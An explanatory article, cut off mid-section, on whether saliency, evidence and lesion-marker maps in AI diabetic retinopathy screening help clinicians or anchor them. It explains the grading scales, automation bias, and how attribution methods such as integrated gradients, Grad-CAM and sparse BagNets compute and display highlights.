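# Explanation maps in AI-assisted retinal diagnosis: do highlighted microaneurysms and vessels help clinicians or anchor them?

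## What does a retinal AI highlight, and how could that help or mislead a clinician?

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage from diabetes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Roughly 30% of people with diabetes have it. The early stages usually cause no symptoms, so health services look for it by photographing the eyes of people who see well. Software can now read these photographs. In 2026, the trade journal Retinal Physician counted three AI systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many systems output only a grade or a recommendation to refer the patient. Others also mark the places on the photograph that appear to support the output. An explanation map is any such visual mark that a developer offers as the reason for an AI's classification.

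Suppose a clinic photographs the eye of a man with diabetes who has noticed nothing wrong. The AI grades the image "mild DR", and a red patch on the screen covers a small dark dot some way above the centre of the image. The dot may be a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a retinal capillary. An ophthalmologist must accept or overrule the grade.

### What the photograph shows

A fundus photograph shows the inner back surface of the eye. The bright disc towards one side is the optic disc, where the nerve fibres leave the eye and the blood vessels converge. The macula, about 5.5 mm across, lies near the centre of the retina, and the fovea in its middle provides the sharpest vision. The vessels branch from the disc across the retina and end in capillaries.

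Microaneurysms are usually the first visible sign of DR. High blood sugar weakens the capillary wall until part of it swells. According to *Cell and molecular targeted therapies for diabetic retinopathy*, a normal capillary is about 10 µm across and a microaneurysm is between 43 and 266 µm. In a photograph, a microaneurysm looks like a tiny red dot. Weakened vessels also leak. Leaked blood forms haemorrhages, which look like dots or larger blots, while other leaked fluid leaves exudates, which *A review on automatic analysis techniques for color fundus photographs* describes as small yellowish spots. In advanced disease, new vessels grow on the optic disc or elsewhere on the retina, and these can bleed into the gel that fills the eye.

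Clinicians grade all this on a five-step scale. Researchers already had a more detailed system for clinical trials, but the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) noted that most physicians did not use it because it had too many levels and rules to remember. So a workshop in 2002 drew up a simpler one. *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (2003) presents it as the consensus of 31 specialists from 16 countries. The table follows the summaries in Cleland's *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale* (2023) and in *Advances in cell therapies using stem cells/progenitors as a novel approach*.

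| Grade | Name | What the grader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No DR | No visible lesions |
| 1 | Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate non-proliferative | More than microaneurysms (for example haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton wool spots), but less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe non-proliferative | Any of: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants; beaded veins in at least two quadrants; prominent abnormal small vessels within the retina in at least one |
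| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into the gel or in front of the retina |

### Why mild disease comes down to a few dots

Grade 1 consists only of microaneurysms, so telling mild disease from none depends on whether a grader finds and recognises a few dots. Experts often miss or misidentify them. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three ophthalmologists grade 1,958 photographs, then compared their majority grade with the consensus that three retina specialists reached by discussing every disagreement. The two grades differed in 193 cases. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the differences and artefacts for 20%, since dust or a flaw on the lens can look just like a lesion. Another 16% were disagreements over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which determines whether the eye is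 grade 1 or 2 when no other lesion is present.

An ophthalmologist cannot always settle that last dispute from the photograph. *Role of Microaneurysms in the Pathogenesis and Therapy of Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that microaneurysms look the same as tiny dot haemorrhages, and that telling them apart takes fluorescein angiography. In that test, a clinician injects a dye that makes microaneurysms light up while haemorrhages stay dark. The dye can cause nausea, vomiting and shock, so clinicians don't use it for frequent screening. A red patch over the dot cannot replace this test, because the AI works from the same photograph as the ophthalmologist.

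Graders also differ on which lesions they allow in the mildest grade. The Scottish protocol in Cleland's comparison puts microaneurysms and haemorrhages together in its first grade, and *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, a study from Oslo, allowed dot haemorrhages under "mild" while using the international scale. An AI trained on one group's grades may therefore disagree with a clinician from another group even when neither has misread the image.

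A mild grade affects a patient's care less than a moderate one. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, an evaluation in Liberia, follows a common convention and counts only moderate or worse disease as a reason for referral. The usual advice for mild disease is close monitoring and better control of blood sugar. But help with finding lesions could plausibly matter most at the mild stage, so Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose it for their experiment in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*.

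Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a human or machine grader flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the grader clears. The first FDA clearance was based on a trial of 900 primary care patients, for which Retinal Physician gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for DR worse than mild. At those rates, the system would miss about 13 of every 100 patients with such disease and falsely flag about 9 of every 100 without it.

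The network outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an image is called diseased. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Krause and colleagues set theirs low. Their algorithm disagreed with the specialists' consensus on 257 images, and its grade was too high by two steps or more in 53 of these but too low by as much in only 3. The specialists had the opposite tendency when they graded alone, with a specificity of 99% for moderate or worse disease but a sensitivity between 74.4% and 82.1%. The model of Djoumessi and colleagues showed the same pattern as the specialists, with a sensitivity of 70.9% and a specificity of 97.7% for any DR. The errors that a clinician has to catch therefore depend on the product. If the threshold is low, she will see many highlights on healthy eyes, but if it is high, the greater danger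 is a diseased eye that the AI passes as normal, where there may be nothing to highlight.

### Three kinds of highlight

The red patch in the example could come from any of three quite different procedures, and the screen may give no hint which.

A highlighted patch may belong to an attribution map, also called a saliency map. After the classifier has produced its answer, a program scores how much each pixel or region contributed to that answer and displays the scores as a heatmap. The patch is then an estimate that this region pushed the classifier's output towards "mild DR". Djoumessi and colleagues argue that such heatmaps do not reflect how the model really decides. They had built a rival method, so their verdict needs independent support, but there is a real gap between the map and the decision, since the classifier would have given the same answer if nobody had computed the map.

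An evidence map is part of the model's calculation. Djoumessi and colleagues used a sparse BagNet, a network that treats the photograph as many small overlapping squares of 33 by 33 pixels. It scores each square separately for signs of DR, and the average score determines the prediction. The coloured map displays these scores, so if the red patch comes from this kind of model, the region under it contributed to the result by a known amount.

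The ophthalmologist can see which square counted toward the score, but not whether the model responded to a microaneurysm or to a bend in a vessel beside it. Krause and colleagues note that a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less of an image 299 pixels wide. In the 512-pixel-wide images that Djoumessi and colleagues used, the same lesion would cover about three of the 1,089 pixels in a square.

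The patch may also be a lesion marker, a box or outline drawn by a model trained to find lesions. In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) studied a system in daily use at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark that outlines lesions in black and adds yellow bars at the side of the photograph to show that it has detected some. A lesion marker shows the ophthalmologist where there may be a lesion, but it doesn't explain how a classifier reached its grade, which may have been based on something else.

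If a highlighted dot turns out to be dust, a lesion marker on it is wrong. An attribution map or evidence map that highlights the dust may still be accurate, because the model may have responded to it, and in that case the map exposes a bad prediction. If the dot is a real microaneurysm but the classifier responded to something else in the image, a lesion marker on the dot is correct, but an attribution map that highlights it is false, however convincing it looks.

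Clinicians can easily confuse the three, because developers redraw one kind in the style of another. Djoumessi and colleagues turned their evidence map into up to twelve blue boxes per image, which look much like the output of a lesion detector. They warned that some boxes might contain healthy retina. The limit of twelve also left some lesions outside any box, so an unmarked area could still contain lesions.

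### Two hypotheses about the clinician

The argument for showing the patch is that it can help with both kinds of error described above. If the ophthalmologist would have overlooked the dot, the patch takes her to it, and she can judge it under magnification. If the AI is wrong, she can check the patch, see a speck of dust where the lesion should be, and reject the grade. If the AI gave only the grade "mild DR", she would have to search the whole retina to refute it. There is some support for this from clinical decision support more generally, where *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations led users to think for longer when they disagreed with a model.

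But the same paper also warns that an explanation can give a false impression of correctness and rigour, making users less vigilant. A wrong grade with a red patch looks as if someone had already checked it. The patch also draws attention away from the rest of the image, so a clinician may confirm the highlighted dot but miss a haemorrhage near the edge or a different disease. The Danish ophthalmologists whom Bach and colleagues interviewed found the markings efficient but also deceptive, because the software checks only for DR and not for glaucoma or tumours.

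Psychologists distinguish several ways this could go wrong. One is anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually by too little. Here the starting point is the AI's grade or its highlight. The original account mainly concerned numerical prediction. It fits a severity grade fairly well, since a clinician who starts from "moderate" may settle on "mild" when the truth is "none". A highlighted place is not a number, so extending the term to it needs separate evidence. Tversky and Kahneman also stress that such shortcuts usually work. Starting from a good AI's answer is often sensible, and it does harm only if the clinician adjusts too little when the answer is wrong.

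Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, uses a definition from earlier automation research that separates two errors. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as when the ophthalmologist accepts "mild DR" on the basis of a dust speck. In an omission error, she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the effect seems to be strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, which is when an explanation map has least to show. Anchoring can occur in a careful search that starts from the wrong place, whereas automation bias means that the search stops early or never begins.

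The resulting behaviour, accepting wrong AI advice, is called over-reliance. Agreeing with correct advice does not count, even when the clinician gives it little thought, so an experiment can detect over-reliance only on images where the AI errs. A more accurate AI does not remove the problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which concerns drug orders rather than images, notes that highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, making users less able to catch the remaining failures. It also describes people who looked at the contradicting information and still made the error. If that carries over to retinal images, an ophthalmologist could look directly at the highlighted dust speck and still not recognise it as dust.

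Researchers test the two hypotheses with reader studies, in which clinicians grade images under different kinds of assistance and are scored against a reference diagnosis. To measure the map's effect, a study must at least compare images shown with the AI's answer alone with images shown with both the answer and the map. Djoumessi and colleagues included both conditions, along with one without AI. Each condition had 60 photographs, divided equally among grades 0, 1 and 2. The model had misclassified a quarter of them, so that readers would see its mistakes often enough to measure. Such a set contains far more disease than ordinary screening does. In the English programme, 65.4% of people screened have no observable DR, according to Retinal Physician.

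The scores are also only as reliable as the reference diagnosis. Krause and colleagues compared the majority grade of their three retina specialists with the consensus the same three reached after discussion, and found that the majority grade missed 11.9% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. If a study uses a weaker reference, a reader who follows a correct highlight to a lesion the reference graders overlooked will be marked wrong.

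## How are the highlights computed?

The classifier receives a fundus photograph as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel in each of three colour channels. A 512 × 512 pixel image has 786,432 values. The network computes a single DR score from these values through many layers of arithmetic. An attribution method then divides that score among the input values. There is more than one defensible way to do this, so two methods can give different maps for the same network and the same photograph.

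### Plain gradients and guided backpropagation

The simplest map shows the gradient of the score. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score F changes when pixel value xᵢ increases very slightly and all other pixels stay the same. Software finds the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass (backpropagation), which starts at the score and multiplies the rates of change layer by layer back to the image. Pixels with large gradients get strong colours.

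A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a photograph contains two microaneurysm patches with strengths x₁ and x₂, and the score is min(1, x₁ + x₂). If x₁ = x₂ = 1, the sum is 2, so making either lesion slightly fainter leaves the score at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero and the map is blank, although the two lesions are the only reason for the high score.

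*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the same failure in a function with a single input. Plain gradients violate a property called sensitivity, which requires that if an image and a reference image differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature receives some of the credit. Real networks also have flat stretches. The last step, which converts a raw score into a probability, levels off near 0 and 1, so the gradient of the probability can be weakest when the network is most confident.

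Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass to get a cleaner picture. Most layers of these networks end in a ReLU, a function that leaves positive values alone and sets negative values to zero. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU blocks the backward signal if its input was negative in the forward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a rule that also blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative.

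| ReLU's forward input | Backward signal arriving | Plain gradient passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The extra rule removes the influence of units that lower the activation under study, which makes the images much sharper. But Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient. The values don't add up to the score, and the method discards negative signals that may have carried evidence against DR. The method also fails on the two microaneurysms. A network can compute min(1, x₁ + x₂) as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the input to that ReLU is −1, so no signal passes back to either microaneurysm.

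*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes another weakness. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the guided backpropagation map for "cat" looked almost the same as the map for "dog". If the same happens with retinal images, a map for "mild DR" could look much like one for "severe DR" in the same eye.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat stretch by looking at more than the finished photograph. They choose a baseline, an image meant to contain no signal, and blend it step by step into the photograph. At each step they compute the gradient. They then average the gradients for each pixel and multiply by the amount that the pixel changed between the baseline and the photograph:

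IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here IGᵢ(x) is the attribution to pixel i, F is the network's score, x is the photograph and x′ is the baseline. The values of pixel i in the photograph and the baseline are xᵢ and x′ᵢ. As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves from the baseline to the photograph. The integral gives the average gradient along the way.

In the example with two microaneurysms, the baseline sets both strengths to zero. At blend α, each lesion has strength α and the score is min(1, 2α). Each gradient is 1 while the score rises, until α reaches 0.5, and 0 once the score is flat. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5 over the path, and since each strength changes by 1, each lesion receives an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions sum to 1, which is the score.

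Integrated gradients always add up to the score of the photograph minus the score of the baseline, a property called completeness. Developers can use this property to check the computation, because software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With 5 evenly spaced steps, each lesion in the example gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8, so a fifth of the score is missing. With 25 steps, the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise developers to add steps if the total falls short.

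They also prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to image, integrated gradients is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs equally. This is a reason to prefer it to the other single-path methods, but it gives little basis for comparison with other kinds of methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, notes that several different sets of axioms single out the same straight-line method, and that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

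Attribution methods can divide credit for the same score differently, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, shows. Suppose the score is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order and averages the results, which gives each input 0.5. If the inputs were two lesions, one map would highlight a single lesion and the other would highlight both. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the methods "somewhat subjective".

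### The baseline and a dark lesion

The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the two-lesion example already contained the first microaneurysm at full strength, its score would be 1, the same as the photograph's, and both lesions would get zero attribution. An integrated-gradients map shows why the photograph scored higher than the baseline, but clinicians rarely see the baseline.

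A black image is a common baseline, and a reasonable one for photographs of everyday objects, where black suggests that nothing is there. In a fundus photograph, however, microaneurysms and haemorrhages are darker than the surrounding retina, so black is closer to the lesion than to healthy tissue. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is therefore small at the lesion. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) warn in *Attribution in Scale and Space* that a black baseline suppresses important features of low intensity.

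The sign can also change. A simple detector for dark spots might compute its score as the brightness of the rim around a spot minus the brightness of its centre. If the rim has brightness 0.5 in the photograph and the centre 0.2, the score is 0.3. The gradient is always +1 for the rim and −1 for the centre, and the integrated gradients are as follows:

| Baseline | Attribution to the rim | Attribution to the dark centre | Sum |
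|---|---|---|---|
| Black (both 0) | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Healthy retina (both 0.5) | 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 |

Both rows have the same detector, photograph and total. A display that colours only positive values would show a ring around the microaneurysm for the first row and the microaneurysm itself for the second.

Sundararajan and colleagues found the first pattern when they applied their method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades DR. Attributions were negative inside lesions and positive at the edges, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. They may be right, but the map alone cannot establish this, because the toy detector gives the same pattern for a dark spot while using the centre as much as the rim.

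Several groups have tried other baselines. *Case Study* (2017), an early application of integrated gradients to DR, used a half-grey image. It reports that the method could find potential lesions in general, though local noise interfered in single pixels. Half-grey makes particular sense after a preprocessing step that Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*. They subtract the local average colour from each photograph and map that average to 50% grey, so ordinary retina becomes grey and lesions stand out. Preprocessing can also change what an array of zeros represents. After Djoumessi and colleagues normalise brightness by the mean and standard deviation of their training images, zeros represent average brightness rather than black.

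Random noise is another possible starting image, but it contains small dark and bright specks. Xu and colleagues show that blending from noise can create features that aren't in the photograph, which leads to spurious highlights. They propose starting with a completely blurred version of the photograph instead and accumulating gradients as it is gradually sharpened. Blurring removes small details first, so the method also shows the scale at which the network detects its evidence. For a microaneurysm, that scale would be near the sharp end of the path.

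The most ambitious proposal is a baseline that shows the same patient without the disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use a generative model to produce one. The baseline must look like a plausible medical image, stay close to the original, and contain almost no evidence of disease that the classifier can detect. On three medical datasets, these baselines gave more faithful attributions than black, blurred or random ones. The motivating examples are pressure recordings of the oesophagus and chest X-rays, so the case for using the method on fundus photographs rests on analogy. The method does seem well suited to a microaneurysm on a healthy background.

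Generating the baseline requires a second model, which can make mistakes. A pixel that is the same in the baseline and the photograph always gets a value of zero, so highlights can appear only where the generator changed the image. If the generator leaves a microaneurysm in place, the map will not mark it, even if the classifier relied on it. A developer can catch some of these failures by checking that the baseline's score is near zero.

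### Grad-CAM and the size of a microaneurysm

Grad-CAM works on regions instead of pixels. The layers of a convolutional network produce feature maps, grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Early grids are fine and respond to simple patterns such as edges. Later grids are coarser but respond to more meaningful ones. Selvaraju and colleagues take the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, and first work out how important each of its feature maps is for the chosen class:

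wₖᶜ = (1/Z) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The letter c stands for the class, for example "DR", and yᶜ is the network's score for it before conversion into a probability. Aᵏ is feature map number k, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is its value in row i and column j. Z is the number of cells in the map. The weight wₖᶜ is therefore the average gradient of the class score over all the cells of that feature map. (The original paper writes this weight as α.) The second formula combines the maps:

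Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ wₖᶜ Aᵏ)

In each cell, the program multiplies each feature map's value by that map's weight, adds the products, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting grid is Lᶜ. Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values 4 and 1 gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 and is highlighted. A cell with values 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which becomes 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because they probably belong to other classes. In a retina, they might be areas that the network treated as signs of health. Grad-CAM takes its gradients only at the finished photograph, so it can fail in the same way as plain gradients if the output of a layer between the feature maps and the score no longer changes with its input.

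The grid is much coarser than the lesions. A ResNet-50, a standard network for this work, halves the width of the image five times before its last feature map, so each cell is 2⁵ = 32 pixels wide. A 512-pixel image becomes a grid of 16 by 16 cells. Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2019) built a different network for DR grading in *DR|GRADUATE*, but it has the same ratio, reducing a 640-pixel image to a 20 by 20 grid.

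*Cell and molecular targeted therapies for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 43 to 266 µm for microaneurysms. Many fundus cameras cover a field of 45 degrees, and one degree corresponds to roughly 0.3 mm of retina, so the photograph spans about 13.5 mm. If the image is 512 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 26 µm. A microaneurysm is then between 1.6 and 10 pixels across, while a grid cell is 32 pixels wide, or about 0.84 mm. The largest microaneurysm fills about 8% of its cell and the smallest about 0.2%. Grad-CAM can highlight the cell, but it cannot show which of its 1,024 pixels mattered.

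A cell may be highlighted because of something outside its borders, since its value depends on a larger part of the image. In the network of Araújo and colleagues, each cell's value depends on a square 156 pixels wide, although neighbouring cells are only 32 pixels apart. In ResNet-50, which is much deeper, the square is even larger.

Developers can apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer with finer cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the resulting maps distinguish much less well between classes. Van Craenendonck and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one whose maps agreed best, on average, with experts' outlines of lesions. This is sensible for finding lesions but less convincing as a way to explain the network's output, because it favours maps that look right to a specialist, whether or not they show what the network used.

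Another remedy is to enlarge the Grad-CAM grid to the size of the photograph and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The result, called Guided Grad-CAM, has fine detail inside the highlighted regions. All of that detail comes from guided backpropagation, so it has the weaknesses described above. A microaneurysm in a cell that Grad-CAM set to zero also disappears from the combined map.

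### From numbers to colours

All of these methods produce numerical scores, which a program then turns into a picture. Xu and colleagues note that users almost never see the scores themselves. The choices made in this conversion can change the picture as much as the choice of method.

Software usually interpolates between the cells when it lays a 16 by 16 grid over a 512-pixel photograph. A single active cell becomes a soft patch that fades to nothing over a width of 64 pixels, about 1.7 mm of retina. The patch gets its shape from the interpolation, even though it looks like the outline of something. It is brightest at the centre of the cell, which may be up to 16 pixels from the lesion both horizontally and vertically. If the lesion is only a few pixels wide, that is enough to put the peak on a neighbouring vessel. Araújo and colleagues smooth their map with a bell-shaped filter whose standard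 deviation is 26 pixels, which gives more weight to the centre of the area each cell draws on. The size of their highlights also depends on the filter rather than the lesion.

Pixel-level maps raise a different problem, because each pixel has three attribution values, one per colour channel. Van Craenendonck and colleagues keep the largest, while Sundararajan and colleagues combine all three. If the values are 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, the largest is 0.6 but the sum is zero, so the same pixel could appear as strong evidence in one display and as irrelevant in another.

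Thresholds remove weak values from the map. To draw boxes around everyday objects, Selvaraju and colleagues discard everything below 15% of the map's maximum and box the largest connected region that remains. This works for a photograph of one dog, but in an eye with a large haemorrhage and three microaneurysms, the same method would box only the haemorrhage. A low threshold instead lets noise through and scatters marks over healthy retina.

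Colour scales can hide or exaggerate evidence. If a program scales each map to its own maximum, every map has a bright red spot, even that of a healthy eye whose highest value is tiny. If one lesion scores 10 and a microaneurysm 0.5, the microaneurysm gets 5% of the colour range and the reader will probably not see it. Djoumessi and colleagues explain that some boxes in their figures surround areas that look empty on the coloured map because the evidence there is positive but too small for the colour scale to show.

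### The sparse BagNet

The evidence map of Djoumessi and colleagues goes through the same display steps, but its numbers are the evidence values that the sparse BagNet gives to overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Neighboring patches start 8 pixels apart (the stride), so a 512-by-512-pixel image yields about 60 by 60, or 3,600, patches. To make a prediction, the network averages the patch values for each class, and a softmax function converts the averages for "DR" and "no DR" into probabilities.

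The BagNet differs from a network like the ResNet-50 in strictly limiting what each value in its grid can depend on. The ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps and then applies a single set of weights, so its class score is also an average over a grid. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM, before it removes negative values, recovers exactly that grid. However, a cell in the ResNet-50's grid may reflect distant parts of the eye, whereas a BagNet value depends only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The overlap between patches also helps a little in locating a small lesion, because the lesion usually lies in about 16 patches, and the area they share is smaller than any one of them.

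Training minimises a loss with two parts:

Loss = CE(f(X, θ), y) + λ × Σ |Aᶜᵢⱼ|

X is the photograph, θ is the network's adjustable parameters, f(X, θ) is the network's prediction and y is the correct label. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. Aᶜᵢⱼ is the evidence for class c in the patch at row i and column j. The second part, an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of all the Aᶜᵢⱼ, and λ sets how much the total counts.

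The penalty applies to all evidence in the map, so during training a patch keeps a nonzero value only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Most of the map therefore goes to zero, and a few patches stand out. Without the penalty, the network could spread faint evidence over the whole retina and reach the same average, leaving a clinician no particular area to inspect. But the penalty also reduces weak evidence of real lesions, so an uncoloured area may still contain a faint lesion. Djoumessi and colleagues chose λ as a compromise between a sparse map and an accurate classifier.

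Averaging over so many patches also gives a single microaneurysm little weight. If it affects 16 patches out of 3,600, each needs an evidence value of 225 to raise the average by 1. The network by Araújo and colleagues also computes its grade from a map, but it takes the maximum instead of the average, on the reasoning that the worst lesion determines the grade. One cell is therefore enough for the network to classify an eye as diseased, even if that cell is a false alarm.

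By design, the BagNet always uses the map to calculate its prediction, even for photographs it gets wrong. But it also uses a map of evidence for "no DR", and the prediction depends on how the two maps compare. The clinician sees only the map of evidence for disease.

The design also doesn't guarantee that the network scored a patch for the right reason. Within each patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the BagNet is as opaque as any other deep network. It learned only from image-level labels, so it could have learned to give a high score to any small pattern that was more common in diseased eyes. Djoumessi and colleagues list drusen among the contents of highlighted patches. Drusen are yellowish deposits under the retina that are typical of a different disease, age-related macular degeneration.

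The small patches also reduce accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. On the main test set, the BagNet's AUC was 0.904 and a ResNet-50's was 0.935, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. Djoumessi and colleagues describe the two as comparable, which is fair for overall accuracy (90.6% against 91.4%) but a little generous for AUC. The BagNet was ahead on some of the ten external datasets.

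They acknowledge that the method's main limit is with lesions that cover large parts of the retina, as in advanced DR. A patch is about 0.87 mm wide, which is several times larger than a microaneurysm but fits only a fragment of a large haemorrhage or a long beaded vein. The network scores each patch alone, so it cannot join the fragments. It also cannot account for how close a patch is to the fovea unless the patch itself contains a clue. The design suits early DR because the lesions at that stage are small, separate spots.

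### Outlines of lesions and vessels

Lesion markers and vessel overlays come from segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel a label such as "microaneurysm", "vessel" or "background". Many of these networks use a design called U-Net. The first half of the network shrinks the image to recognise what is in it, and the second half enlarges the result back to full size, using fine detail from the early layers to place the borders accurately.

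Li and Tao (2026), in *A vessel-guided multi-task deep learning framework with visual interpretability*, combine a network that outlines vessels with a classifier for several eye diseases. The two share their early layers. The program shrinks the finished vessel outline and feeds it into the classifier, so the outline influences the diagnosis. But the classifier also receives a summary of the whole image by a separate route, and the vessel overlay cannot show how much any vessel mattered. Li and Tao use Grad-CAM to estimate that. A screen from this system could therefore show two coloured layers, one for where the vessels are and one for an estimate of what drove the diagnosis.

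The vessel part of the network learns by maximising the overlap between its outline and a reference outline. The usual measure of overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of pixels the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their pixel counts. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, and Li and Tao report 0.831 for vessels. Pixel accuracy would be a poor guide, because a network that labelled every pixel as background would be right about almost all of them.

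A small misalignment lowers the Dice score much more for microaneurysms than for larger lesions. If an expert outlines a square of 2 by 2 pixels and the network marks the same square one pixel to the right, they share 2 pixels out of 4 and Dice is 0.5. The same shift on a haemorrhage of 20 by 20 pixels gives 0.95. In the Indian dataset IDRiD, microaneurysms also make up only 1% of the pixels that experts marked as lesions, compared with 47% for haemorrhages and 44% for hard exudates, according to Van Craenendonck and colleagues. Missing every microaneurysm would therefore barely lower a network's score on a measure that pools all lesion pixels.

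The greatest obstacle to training a segmentation network is the short supply of reference outlines. The networks behind attribution maps and the BagNet learn from a grade for the whole image, which screening services already produce. Djoumessi and colleagues had 34,350 such images for training. Reference outlines require a specialist to outline every lesion in each photograph, and IDRiD has them for 81 images. Araújo and colleagues observe that some ophthalmologists outline only clusters of lesions while others mark each lesion separately. A segmentation network will reproduce the habits of whoever drew its training outlines.

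## Do the highlights fall on microaneurysms and other lesions?

Researchers can also test an explanation map by measuring how well it agrees with specialists' outlines of lesions. This comparison shows how plausible the map is, meaning how well it matches what a clinician expects to see, but not whether the classifier used the highlighted areas. An ophthalmologist using the map needs to know how often a highlight contains a lesion and how many lesions she would miss if she looked only at the highlights.

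### Precision, recall and other scores

Localisation precision is the share of highlighted regions that contain a lesion marked by experts. Recall is the share of marked lesions that lie under a highlight. Suppose an AI puts 12 boxes on a photograph of an eye with 40 lesions, and 11 of the boxes hit a lesion. Precision is 11/12, or 92%. If no box contains more than one lesion, recall is at most 11/40, or 28%. Even if all 12 boxes hit a lesion, recall would be at most 30%. A program that highlighted the entire retina would have 100% recall, but its map would be useless.

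Pixel-based scores can make the same map look much worse. If each box is 33 pixels wide, no boxes overlap and each lesion covers 10 pixels, then the boxes cover 13,068 pixels, of which only 110 belong to lesions.

| Score | What it counts | Result for the 12 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation precision | Boxes that contain a lesion | 11 of 12, or 92% |
| Recall | Lesions that lie in a box | 11 of 40, or 28% |
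| Dice coefficient | Overlap in pixels between the boxes and the lesions: 2 × 110 / (13,068 + 400) | 0.016 |
| Pointing game | Whether the map's single strongest point lies on a lesion | Depends on one pixel |
| Any contact | Whether any highlighted pixel lies on a lesion | Yes |

Published studies use all five, so a score means little unless the reader knows the rule behind it.

Precision also depends on how diseased the eye is, because a random box is more likely to hit a lesion when there are more of them. In a photograph 512 pixels wide, the retina fills about 206,000 pixels and one box covers 1,089. If tiny lesions were scattered evenly, a random box would contain at least one of them 19% of the time with 40 lesions and less than 2% of the time with three. Large haemorrhages are even easier to hit by chance.

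### Attribution maps on the IDRiD photographs

Several of the comparisons use IDRiD, the Indian dataset with lesion outlines for 81 photographs. Two retinal specialists drew and reviewed the outlines, which mark microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates and soft exudates (also called cotton wool spots). Van Craenendonck and colleagues used them for an early systematic test of attribution methods, when most papers on DR applied one method and showed a few maps as illustrations. They trained three standard networks, VGG16, InceptionV3 and ResNet50, to grade DR, and ran ten attribution methods on each.

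They decided against the Dice coefficient because it treats broad maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, so differently from pixel-level ones. Instead they divided each photograph into a grid of 10 by 10 cells. In each cell they added up the lesion pixels, giving more weight to the rarer types, so that a microaneurysm pixel counted about 47 times as much as a haemorrhage pixel. They also added up the heatmap's values in each cell, and then compared the 15 highest cells of the two grids:

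ECS = |E₁₅ ∩ H₁₅| / min(15, n)

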